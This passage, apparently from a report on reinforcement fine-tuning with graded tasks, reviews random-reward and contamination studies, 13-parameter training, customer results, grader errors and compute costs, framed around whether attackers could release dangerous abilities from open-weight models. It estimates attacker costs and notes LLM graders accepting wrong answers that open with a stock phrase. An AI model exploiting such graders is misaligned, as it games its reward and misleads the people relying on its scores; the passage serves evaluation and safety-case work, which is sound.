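Yue and colleagues got similar results with six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each, the trained model's success rate in one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the starting model's success rate in 256 attempts. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by imitating its long solutions, beat its starting model at every number of attempts, so comparing success rates in this way can detect an increase in ability. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would eventually increase ability too.

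### Random rewards

If RLVR mostly releases ability, the grades may not need to carry much information. Shao and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by assigning grades at random. Their paper, *Spurious Rewards*, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 from random grades, 29.1 from correct grades, and 24.6 from grades that rewarded matching a wrong answer key. Random or wrong grades often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

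Shao and colleagues attribute learning from random grades to the clipping limit in GRPO, which might favour habits that the model already has. Without the limit, the updates should cancel out, because a given token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Suppose the limit is 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1, because its upper limit would be 1.08, but updates stop pushing it down once it reaches 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up at 0.012. Over many random updates, common choices tend to become more common. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing computer code, which seems to help them with mathematics, and on this account the random grades just made them do it more.

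Others doubt this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grader errors, describes work that found the clipping effect too small to carry a signal, and found that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards if they are strong enough. The survey treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping limits and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the effect of the prompt rather than the grader. Its experiments trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of problems, with random grades. The outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, as it also did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction alone apparently brings out some useful mathematical behaviour, which random updates can then strengthen.

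A meaningless prompt can raise a model's score nearly as much as reinforcement learning with random grades. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe one that, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu conclude that a paper claiming better reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least show higher scores than good prompting gets from the model before that training.

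### Leaked test problems

Some of these gains may have arisen because the models had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) in which models read the first 60% of a benchmark problem and had to continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of the Qwen2.5 models.

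*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its own technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, since the training and test problems in the MATH dataset closely resemble each other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that, by its account, switch the model from reasoning to recall.

A higher score that comes from recalling answers reflects neither new nor released ability, so it should not worry anyone who relies on an inability argument. Contamination therefore makes reinforcement fine-tuning look more powerful than it is. This casts some doubt on the results from training on a single example, which rest mainly on MATH500 and a smaller model from the same family. Recall cannot fully explain those results, though, because leaked mathematics questions would not account for that model's gain in school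 science.

### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited how much the model could change instead of the amount of training data. Ordinary LoRA trains millions of added weights on a model of this size. Their version prepares a few fixed random adjustments to the model's layers and trains only the strength of each adjustment. If all the layers share the same strengths, the method can train as few as one value.

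Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached about 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained values (26 bytes). It is unclear how much of an improvement this was, because Morris and colleagues put the untrained model at 76% in their text but at 88.2% in their results table, where 76% is a smaller model's score. The improvement is clearer on harder tests. Across six benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained values, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 196 values raised the average to 53.2%, and training all of them raised it to 55.2%. The 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from another group's paper.

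The 13 trained values take up 26 bytes, enough to store 26 letters of English. That is too little to hold a method for solving competition problems, so the trained model's knowledge of mathematics must have been in the original model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 values did much worse than reinforcement learning, reaching 83% on GSM8K. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained values as Qwen models to do equally well, so here too the result is strongest for Qwen, the family with the suspicious test scores.

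The experiment's GSM8K runs went through the full set of 7,500 problems three times, but Morris and colleagues also make a theoretical point that applies to small datasets. In RLVR, the only outside information about the task comes from the prompts and the grades. A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit, and far less when nearly all the answers fail (0.08 bits on average at a success rate of 1%). Someone who trains on 100 tasks, with eight answers to each and ten passes through the set, collects 8,000 grades, or at most one kilobyte of information. That can be plenty for choosing between behaviours a model already has, but it is too little to convey the contents of a textbook chapter.

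Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of pathways that already exist. They traced which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, were active while a model solved problems. Supervised fine-tuning added many new heads, most of which stayed active to the end of training. GRPO switched a few on and off as the reward rose and fell, and ended with a small set. However, their method of identifying important heads is not very reliable. Disabling the supposed reasoning heads in one 7B model raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

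### Evidence of new ability

Some results do not fit the view that RLVR only releases abilities the model already has. The clearest comes from Alam and Rastogi's scheduling puzzles. Before training, the model found the exact right set of activities at least once in 256 attempts for 14% of the test puzzles, and after training it did so for 64%. The most common of its 256 answers was right for 0.4% of the puzzles before training and 34% after. This is the opposite of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The training used only about 1,500 puzzles, which a program generated and graded, and the test puzzles differed from them in length.

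It is harder to say what the model learned. Its solutions usually opened with a list of activities that it presented as sorted by finishing time, yet even the best-trained versions sorted the list correctly only 2% of the time, so they must have been choosing the activities in some other way. On a second puzzle, finding the longest increasing run of numbers within a list (skipping is allowed), training on the final number alone made the model drop its reasoning and just state an answer. Its answers became more accurate, but it got worse at producing the sequence. Alam and Rastogi could predict the trained model's answers quite well from surface features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rise, but could not predict the untrained model's answers from those features. The model had acquired rules of thumb, which can count as new ability if they work, though one would not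 expect them to carry over to other tasks.

Cai and colleagues tried to move the boundary. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had failed in all 256 attempts. They had a teacher model write solutions to these twenty, trained the model to imitate those solutions, and then ran ordinary GRPO on a larger set of problems. Across five models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solvable in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average. GRPO without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results.

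Part of the 9.8-point gain seems to come from fixing a fault that lowered one model's score before training. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, was built for long reasoning, yet Cai and colleagues report that it solved no AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 16.7% in 256, which is worse than random guessing. Park and colleagues measured 40% in a single attempt from a 7B model of the same kind when they allowed it long answers. The fault was most likely a limit on answer length or a problem with reading the answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are more believable. It could solve 30 of 60 AIME problems before training, 31 after GRPO alone and 37 after the full method. The gain of seven problems is modest, and the teacher's sixty solutions presumably account for much of it, since GRPO alone added one.

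Longer training without such help might also add ability. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning expands the range of problems that a model can solve. This is plausible because success on one task can raise the success rate on a related task from practically nothing to one in a few hundred, which is enough for that task to start giving a training signal too. A run has to be long and its tasks varied for this to improve the model much.

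The two sides partly disagree about how many attempts a model should get before it counts as lacking an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing tokens at random would eventually find any solution, so "the model could already do it" means something only with a limit on the number of attempts. They use limits between about a hundred and a thousand. By that standard, a model that finds a solution once in a million attempts lacks the ability, and training that makes the solution common adds it. For attackers with few resources, it matters more that the evidence for added ability involves a teacher, a long training run or well over a thousand tasks. None of the evidence here shows that training on a few dozen graded tasks alone lets a model do something it could not already do in several hundred attempts.

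### What an evaluator could have found

Training that only releases an ability the model already had still makes the model more dangerous for the purposes of a safety case. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to somebody who cannot tell which attempt is right, and training can make the right answer come first. Gains in reliability also compound over tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about once in three.

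However, before publishing a model's weights, a developer can look for ability that a little training would release. If Yue and colleagues are right, the share of tasks a model can solve within 256 attempts is a rough ceiling on the share it will solve in one attempt after simple RLVR, and so far the algorithms have stayed well below that ceiling. Evaluators can measure this share because they usually have a checker for their proxy tasks. They can also try a wide range of prompts, or run a short training job with very few parameters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* suggests training with random rewards to find out how much performance is available without any correct grades. If a model's weights will be public, nobody should accept a claim that it lacks an ability based on only one or two attempts per task with a standard prompt.

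A high success ceiling over repeated attempts is more informative than a low one, because a model that keeps failing may still succeed occasionally. A model that fails a task 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, and at that rate an attacker needs only about a hundred answers for each group that contains a success to train on. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 failures in a row. Repeated failure is even weaker evidence on long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will fail the whole task in all of 256 attempts about 78% of the time, yet someone who trains it on the separate steps might soon have it completing the task regularly. The training would then seem to have added a new ability to do the task, when it had released an existing ability to do the steps. Evaluators can catch this only by testing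 the steps as well as the whole task.

Sampling cannot reveal an ability that training adds, so the developer would have to run the training, with at least as many tasks and as good a teacher as an attacker could get. Gathering enough tasks is feasible, but matching the teacher is much harder because people will keep using an open-weight model after better ones have appeared. The sixty solutions that Cai and colleagues needed for their 7B model could come from a model that did not exist when the developer made its safety case.

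## Training on dozens to hundreds of graded tasks

Most people who consider reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) have more than one graded task and fewer than a thousand. In its customer guide, OpenAI advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples "to determine the usefulness of RFT before investing in a large ...". This advice is for a pilot, and OpenAI does not promise that a pilot will produce most of the available gain. OpenAI also says that dozens of examples can be meaningful if their quality is high, but that more good data is better, partly because a larger set allows larger batches and steadier training. A training file can hold up to 50,000 examples.

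The advice also assumes that the model, o4-mini, can already reason at length and sometimes succeeds at the task. A pilot under these conditions measures how much such a model can improve at that task.

### Results from OpenAI's customers

The early customers in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* wanted the model to write code or configuration files that pass fixed tests, extract facts from messy text, or apply complicated rules correctly. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* relays the results OpenAI published for six of them. One of the six, Ambience Healthcare (2025), also published its own announcement.

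| Customer | Task | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | Accuracy up 39% | Not stated |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical billing codes | 12 points higher | Physicians |
| Harvey | Extracting citations from legal documents | F1 up 20% | Not stated |
| Runloop | Writing code for a payments service | 12% better | Not stated |
| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points higher on complex cases | Not stated |
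| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 from 86% to 90% | Its score before |

(F1 combines two rates, the share of the model's findings that are correct and the share of the correct items that it finds.)

None of these entries gives the number of training examples, so the list isn't evidence that a few hundred are enough. OpenAI also chose which customers to feature, and it had little reason to include failures when launching a product.

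Most of the results are hard to interpret because they lack a starting score. If Accordance's model began at 40% accuracy, an improvement of 39% could mean that it reached 79% or 56%. SafetyKit is the only customer with scores from before and after fine-tuning, and its gain was four points.

Ambience's result is impressive but doesn't measure the effect of training. The company compared its model with 18 board-certified physicians and reported a relative improvement of 27%. If that is the same gap as the 12 points in VentureBeat's list, the physicians scored about 44% and the model about 56%. Neither account gives o4-mini's score before training, and the untrained model may already have beaten the physicians. Harvey's trained model ran faster than GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, but only matched its accuracy, so a customer who cared only about accuracy could have used GPT-4o.

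VentureBeat notes that the successful cases tended to have clear task definitions, structured outputs and reliable ways to check answers. They are evidence only that RFT can help with well-specified office work.

### An outside test with tiny training sets

*Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* provides a more useful test because its author, Jesson, did not work for OpenAI and reported a failure. Jesson trained o4-mini on three tasks through OpenAI's service. Jesson wrote it for TensorZero, whose software runs fine-tuning jobs, so the company has an interest in fine-tuning generally but not especially in OpenAI's version.

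One task was to identify the people, places and organisations in short texts, such as a line of race results with an athlete's name, country and time. RFT on ten examples improved the model's performance on 500 test items. According to Jesson, success on this task depends mostly on learning the expected format and the awkward cases, since the model can already recognise a name. Supervised fine-tuning of a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, on all 127 examples did better and cost 41 cents, compared with $65 for RFT. Someone who already has written answers for a task like this has little reason to use RFT.

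RFT did much better on command-line work, in which the model issues a series of commands to compile software or configure a server. The training data was only two conversations, but they contained 17 model outputs, so the training could apparently grade individual steps instead of whole tasks. RFT improved its model, while supervised fine-tuning made a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, worse, so the comparison between the two methods is weak. The improvement from two conversations is still striking, although another pair might have worked less well.

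RFT made the model worse on the remaining task, customer service for a retailer. Two improvements and one decline are roughly what one would expect if small training sets often help but no one can predict when.

### How the gain grows with the number of tasks

Zhang and colleagues' full results show how much a larger training set adds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 1,000 steps on each set and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The single-problem run in the table is also theirs and omits the entropy bonus that Wang and colleagues used.

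| Training problems | Average score | Share of full gain if the untrained score is 15.0% | Share if it is 37.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5% | 82% | 48% |
| 8 | 44.0% | 84% | 53% |
| 16 | 48.4% | 97% | 90% |
| 128 | 48.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 256 | 48.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 1,209 | 49.6% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are there because the paper gives two different averages for the untrained model, 37.8% in the text and 15.0% in a table. It also reports identical scores for two different training methods on five of the six benchmarks for a Llama model, which looks like a copying error. But with either average for the untrained model, training on 16 problems gave at least 90% of the gain from training on 1,209, and going from 128 problems to 256 added nothing.

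Zhang and colleagues call the drop between 16 problems and 8 a critical threshold. I would not put much weight on its exact position, or on the claim that a sharp threshold exists.

About two-thirds of the drop comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC, which has 40. Both runs scored 69.8% on the MATH benchmark. The drop on GSM8K, from 81.5% to 77.0%, is better evidence because that test has over a thousand questions.

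The number of sampled answers mattered far more than the number of problems. With ordinary GRPO, the average score rose from 27.8% after 5,000 sampled answers to 49.6% after 250,000.

The curve also comes from a small model in the Qwen mathematics family, which improves with almost any training and may have seen some of the test problems. With a 7B model from the same family, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 53.1% using 16 problems, and GRPO reached 54.1% using 1,209. Neither result is strong evidence about models that have to learn a new ability. The best evidence so far that training added an ability comes from Alam and Rastogi's scheduling experiment, which used about 1,500 training puzzles.

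More tasks should help when a job involves many separate rules, as tax and medical coding do. If a rule matters in 1% of cases, a random set of 50 tasks has a 39% chance of including it, compared with 63% for 100 tasks and 95% for 300. A model that only needs to reason more carefully can learn that from any of the tasks, but learning to handle an exception from the grader requires a task in which the exception comes up. This would explain why the mathematics curve flattens so early, and why the curve may not flatten as early in every field.

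### What a graded task costs to make

Graded tasks are unusually easy to get in school mathematics, because textbooks and competitions supply questions with answers. Puzzles can take even less work when a program both generates and solves them. Nearly all the work then goes into writing the program, so a thousand tasks take little more effort than ten. When an expert must write and answer each task, the effort grows with the number of tasks.

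Ambience Healthcare built its test set from complex clinical cases, each requiring a consensus of at least four expert clinicians. If four clinicians each spent fifteen minutes on a case, 100 cases would take 100 hours of expert time. The announcement describes this procedure only for the test cases, and a company might well accept a single opinion on each training case.

The extra opinions make the answer keys more accurate. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently and decide by majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%. But experts often make the same mistake, or disagree because the question is unclear, and then more opinions help less. OpenAI suggests rewriting the prompt, adding context or splitting the task until the experts agree. These revisions can take longer than answering the question did.

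Tasks must also be hard to guess. With four answer choices, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains both right and wrong answers about 90% of the time. Each of these mixed groups produces an update that teaches the model nothing about the subject. With only a few dozen tasks, the model sees each one many times and can memorize which letter is correct. Open-ended questions avoid this, but their answers are harder to check.

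In the example in OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review", and explains why. Guessing would get the short answer right a third of the time, so the explanation counts for half the score. Another language model grades the explanation, following instructions that contain the entire policy, a description of each of five score levels and sample answers at several of them. Before training starts, customers have to set up this grading and, according to OpenAI's use-case guide, test the grading model on a range of answers, including correct ones, to make sure its grades are stable.

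Tasks for agents also need a working environment. One command-line task in Jesson's test is to write a single file that runs as both a Rust and a C++ program and prints Fibonacci numbers. Grading it requires an isolated machine with both compilers and a script that tests the program. Training that samples eight full attempts needs eight clean copies of that machine, so that one attempt can't affect another. Chip design poses a different difficulty. Two circuits that look nothing alike can behave identically, so a fair grader has to simulate them under many combinations of inputs, clock signals and resets.

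### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Training on mathematics problems can improve a model even when most of the answers it is graded against are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems, replacing different shares of the answers with wrong ones. The model averaged 35.9% across six benchmarks when all the answers were right, 34.6% when 60% were wrong, and 31.2% when 90% were wrong. Before training, it averaged 17.6%.

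One reason is that a random wrong key usually has no effect, because the model hardly ever matches it. The run with 60% wrong keys was therefore close to a run on only the 484 problems with correct keys. The run with 90% wrong keys still had about 121 problems with correct keys, yet it did worse than training on the sail problem alone. Useless groups may have taken the place of useful ones, or some wrong keys may have matched the model's mistakes. Other models may tolerate wrong keys less well, since this family can improve even with random grades.

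A faulty grader can do more damage than a faulty answer key because its mistakes follow patterns that the model being trained can learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of graders rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. A program that compares text may reject 12/36 when the key has 1/3. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a program had rejected were correct. Some language models used as graders, including GPT-4o, accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step.

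If the errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let ρ₀ be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a right one. Then

average score = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × R

where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. Training still favours right answers, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

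The same error rates matter much more on hard tasks. If the model is right 2% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 20 right answers, of which the grader accepts 16. It also accepts 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so 86% of the answers it rewards are wrong. Right answers still earn more reward on average, but the run needs many more samples to detect the difference. A grader that is good enough for tasks the model sometimes solves may be useless for tasks it almost never solves, which matter most for an inability argument.

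Grading errors that depend on the form of an answer can be worse than random ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues simulated a grader that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right answers in the usual format, but 45% of right answers in unusual formats. Training with it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. This result is worse than the grader's average error rates would suggest, since it accepted 55% of right answers even when they were in unusual formats, compared with 20% of wrong ones.

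Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them. One method replaces each score r with

(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With the error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, a score of 1 becomes 1.29 and a score of 0 becomes −0.14, and the average scores for right and wrong answers return to 1 and 0. This method raised the average in the simulation to 31.2%, and a related one that needs only ρ₁ raised it to 31.9%. The correction has to replace the advantage GRPO calculates. If a user applies it to the scores beforehand, GRPO cancels it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a customer who controls only the grader in a hosted service cannot use it.

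The paper also compares real graders on the same six benchmarks. For the results in the last column, a small language model rechecked some of the answers the program had rejected, to estimate ρ₁ for the correction.

| Model | Untrained | Checking program | Language model as judge | Program with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |
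| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |

Training on the judge's grades worked less well than training on the program's for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. A stronger judge would presumably do better. But these mathematics problems have definite answers and ought to be easy to judge, and many fields have no program that can check answers. In those fields, a few hundred tasks graded by a mediocre judge may be less useful than a few dozen graded by a reliable one.

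### Telling a gain from noise

Someone with few graded tasks also has few to test on. If a model gets a share p of n test items right, the 95% margin of error on its score is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score near 50% on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points either way. A comparison of two scores is even less certain because both contain error.

| Test items | Margin on one score near 50% | Margin on the difference between two scores, with separate items |
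|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 19.6 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 1,000 (OpenAI's limit for a test file) | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

Testing both models on the same items helps, because only the items where their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose training fixes 12 answers out of 100 and spoils 5, for a gain of seven points. If training had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in seven. If F1 behaves like ordinary accuracy, SafetyKit's four-point gain would exceed the margin only if each score were measured on its own set of roughly 500 items.

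Choosing among saved copies of the model makes small gains look larger. If ten equally good copies each take a 100-item test once, the best can be expected to score up to 8 points above their average by luck. In his data-extraction run, Jesson had only two examples in the validation set, which a customer would use to compare copies during training. The result is credible because he had 500 separate test items.

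A user with 120 graded tasks might therefore do best to train on 20 and test on the other 100. If the flat curve in Zhang and colleagues' experiment holds for the task, more training examples would add very little, so the remaining examples would be more useful for testing whether the training had worked. If the task involves many rare rules, both sets will be too small.

Developers who try RFT before release face the same margins of error, and a test on 100 proxy tasks could easily miss a real gain of five or ten points from a starting score of 50%. But a claim that a model can't do something usually concerns scores near zero, where the margin is much narrower. A model that goes from 0 to 8 correct answers out of 100 has almost certainly improved.

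## Computing cost of a training run

The computing cost of a training run depends on how many answers the model generates during training and how long they are. Training on 16 graded tasks therefore costs about as much as training on 1,209, provided the runs are equally long.

### Counting the operations

To generate one token, a model multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token.

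Learning from the token takes more computation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts the operations for a single weight matrix. The forward pass, which runs the text through the model, takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes two of each, one pair to send the error signal back to earlier layers and one pair to work out how the weights should change. An update requires both passes, so it takes three times as many operations as a forward pass alone, or about 6N per token.

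GRPO usually also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and computing the reference copy's probability for each token takes another 2N. That makes 10N per token, so for a whole run

operations ≈ 10 × N × steps × prompts per step × answers per prompt × tokens per answer

The formula does not include the number of distinct tasks, because answering a prompt takes as much compute the hundredth time as the first.

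This rough estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute when answers are very long. Some training recipes drop the reference copy, which lowers the total to 8N. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N counts only those.

### The bill for the sail problem

Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 128 copies of the sail problem at every step. Over 2,000 steps, this comes to 2,048,000 answers. They capped answers at 3,072 tokens. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed

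2,048,000 × 1,000 × 10 × 1.5 billion ≈ 3 × 10^19 operations

Each experiment ran on eight A100 processors from Nvidia. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training programs achieve much less, partly because a processor generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. At 25% of the maximum, the run takes about 110 GPU-hours, or 14 hours on eight processors. Rental prices vary between providers, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $220.

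The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If every answer ran to the cap, the run would take about 340 GPU-hours. If the processors also managed only 10% of their maximum speed, it would take 840 GPU-hours and cost about $1,700, which an individual could still afford.

Training on 1,209 problems used the same number of answers per step and produced its best saved copy at almost the same point (step 1,560, against 1,540 for the sail problem), so reaching it took almost the same amount of computing. The best copy from the geometry problem came at step 2,000, which supports Wang and colleagues' remark that training on one example saves no computing and may need more. Their ranking of the problems took another 500 steps, which adds a quarter to the computing for anyone who repeats it. Testing added roughly 2% to the operations used in training, because a full run saved 100 copies of the model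 and each wrote about 2,250 answers for the six benchmarks.

Most of the gain cost much less than the full run. The model had reached 69.8% on MATH500 by step 60, after about 61,000 answers. On the same assumptions, those 60 steps took a little over three GPU-hours and cost $7. In those steps, the model mostly learned to finish its answers, which let it use an ability it already had.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers, and their results imply similar amounts of compute. Their model, which was the same size, averaged 27.8% after 5,000 answers and 49.6% after 250,000. At 1,000 tokens per answer, 5,000 answers would take about 16 minutes on one A100, and 250,000 would take about 13 hours.

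### Spending answers more carefully

A user with a fixed number of answers per step can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 answers per prompt while keeping the total fixed, and the results hardly differed. The researchers warn that larger batches, of 2,000 or more, might behave differently.

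Zhang and colleagues' method of training on one problem per step reduces the total instead. With 128 problems and groups of eight, the model writes 135 answers per step instead of 1,024. The number of operations falls even more, about thirtyfold, because the model isn't updated on the 127 answers to the other problems. But the model learns less from each step, since each update uses only one problem. Zhang and colleagues claim a nearly tenfold reduction in the number of answers, which is the more useful figure for estimating a bill.

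Other methods increase the number of answers sampled. Yan and colleagues added 128 problems with written solutions to training and gained 2.6 points in their main comparison. Their method samples answers to both these problems and the ordinary ones, which roughly doubles the number of answers at every step. Two GH200 processors with 96 GB of memory each were still enough to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

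A run can also use less compute by dropping tasks that no longer teach the model anything. Khatri and colleagues permanently remove any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time. This works for them because they have about 53,000 problems. The same rule would have emptied the training set for the sail problem within 100 steps, although the model kept improving for more than a thousand.

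### Memory and LoRA

The number of operations determines how long a run takes, but the hardware must also have enough memory for it. The model's weights usually take two bytes each. For each weight, full training also needs a gradient, which records how the weight should change, and two running averages, which the optimizer (the program that applies the changes) uses to set the size of each step. Many programs store these averages and a second copy of the weights in a more precise format that takes four bytes per number. The table gives a typical arrangement for a model with 7 billion parameters.

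| Contents of memory | Full training, bytes per parameter | Full training, 7B model | LoRA, bytes per parameter | LoRA, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 14 GB | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 14 GB | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Optimizer's running averages | 8 | 56 GB | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Reference copy | 2 | 14 GB | 0 | 0 |
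| Copy for generating answers | 2 | 14 GB | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | 20 | 140 GB | 4 | 28 GB |

The largest A100 has 80 GB of memory, so full training of this model needs at least two, and more in practice because the answers also take up memory. LoRA needs gradients and running averages only for the weights it adds, which are called an adapter. It also doesn't need a separate reference copy, since switching off the adapter restores the original model. The whole run can therefore fit on one processor. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which needed only about 30 GB, so they presumably used eight processors mainly for speed.

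LoRA saves less time than memory. According to Thinking Machines Lab, it uses slightly more than two-thirds of the operations of full training per pass, because it skips most of the work of computing changes to the original weights. This saving applies only to the update, and the model still has to generate every answer, so the total falls by about a fifth, from 10N to about 8N operations per token.

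LoRA performed about as well as full training in tests by Thinking Machines Lab, so these savings need not reduce performance. One comparison trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems. The lab avoided Qwen models for this comparison because their pretraining data was chosen partly to improve mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. LoRA reached the same peak performance as full training even at rank 1, the smallest possible adapter size. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, LoRA and full training improved almost identically and scored similarly on AIME 2024 and 2025.

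The smallest adapter had about 3 million weights. Training used 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per grade, that is at most 320,000 bits of information, which the adapter had more than enough capacity to store. By the same reasoning, Thinking Machines Lab predicted that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's original reinforcement learning run, which used 5.3 million answers, but the lab did not test this.

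To get these results, LoRA needed a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) about ten times that of full training. It also needed adapters on all the model's layers, since adapters on the attention layers alone did worse. Thinking Machines Lab found the best learning rate for each method by trying many, which multiplied the number of runs. Anyone who uses its published settings avoids most of those extra runs.

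Hugging Face's guide, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, repeats the comparison with a different model, SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps, a rank-1 adapter earned about the same reward as full training and used much less memory. This is a limited check because it compares rewards during training, not scores on a separate test. Morris and colleagues reduced the number of trained values much further, to 13, but lost about a third of the gain. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA as widely used for reinforcement fine-tuning.

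Both requirements grow in proportion to model size. The next table covers a modest run of 100 steps, with 512 answers per step and 4,000 tokens per answer, at the same speed and rent as before.

| Parameters | Memory with LoRA | Memory with full training | A100 GPU-hours, full training | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6 GB | 30 GB | 11 | $22 |
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 140 GB | 51 | $100 |
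| 70 billion | 280 GB | 1,400 GB | 510 | $1,000 |

With LoRA, the weights of the largest model fit on four A100s, compared with 18 for full training. A small company can afford to rent either number, but coordinating 18 processors takes more engineering than coordinating four.

Mixture-of-experts models need little compute for their size but still need a lot of memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly as many operations as a 3-billion-parameter model. But all 30 billion parameters have to fit in memory, which takes about 120 GB with LoRA.

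### How gains grow with spending

Khatri and colleagues studied what happens when a run gets much bigger. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the share of answers that were correct on 1,000 similar problems held out from training. They found that this score followed an S-shaped curve:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing used so far, R_0 is the score at the start, R_C is the score at C, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited computing. C_mid is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For B = 2, which is close to the value they estimated for their best recipe, the formula gives these results:

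| Computing used | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of C_mid | 1% |
| Half of C_mid | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% |
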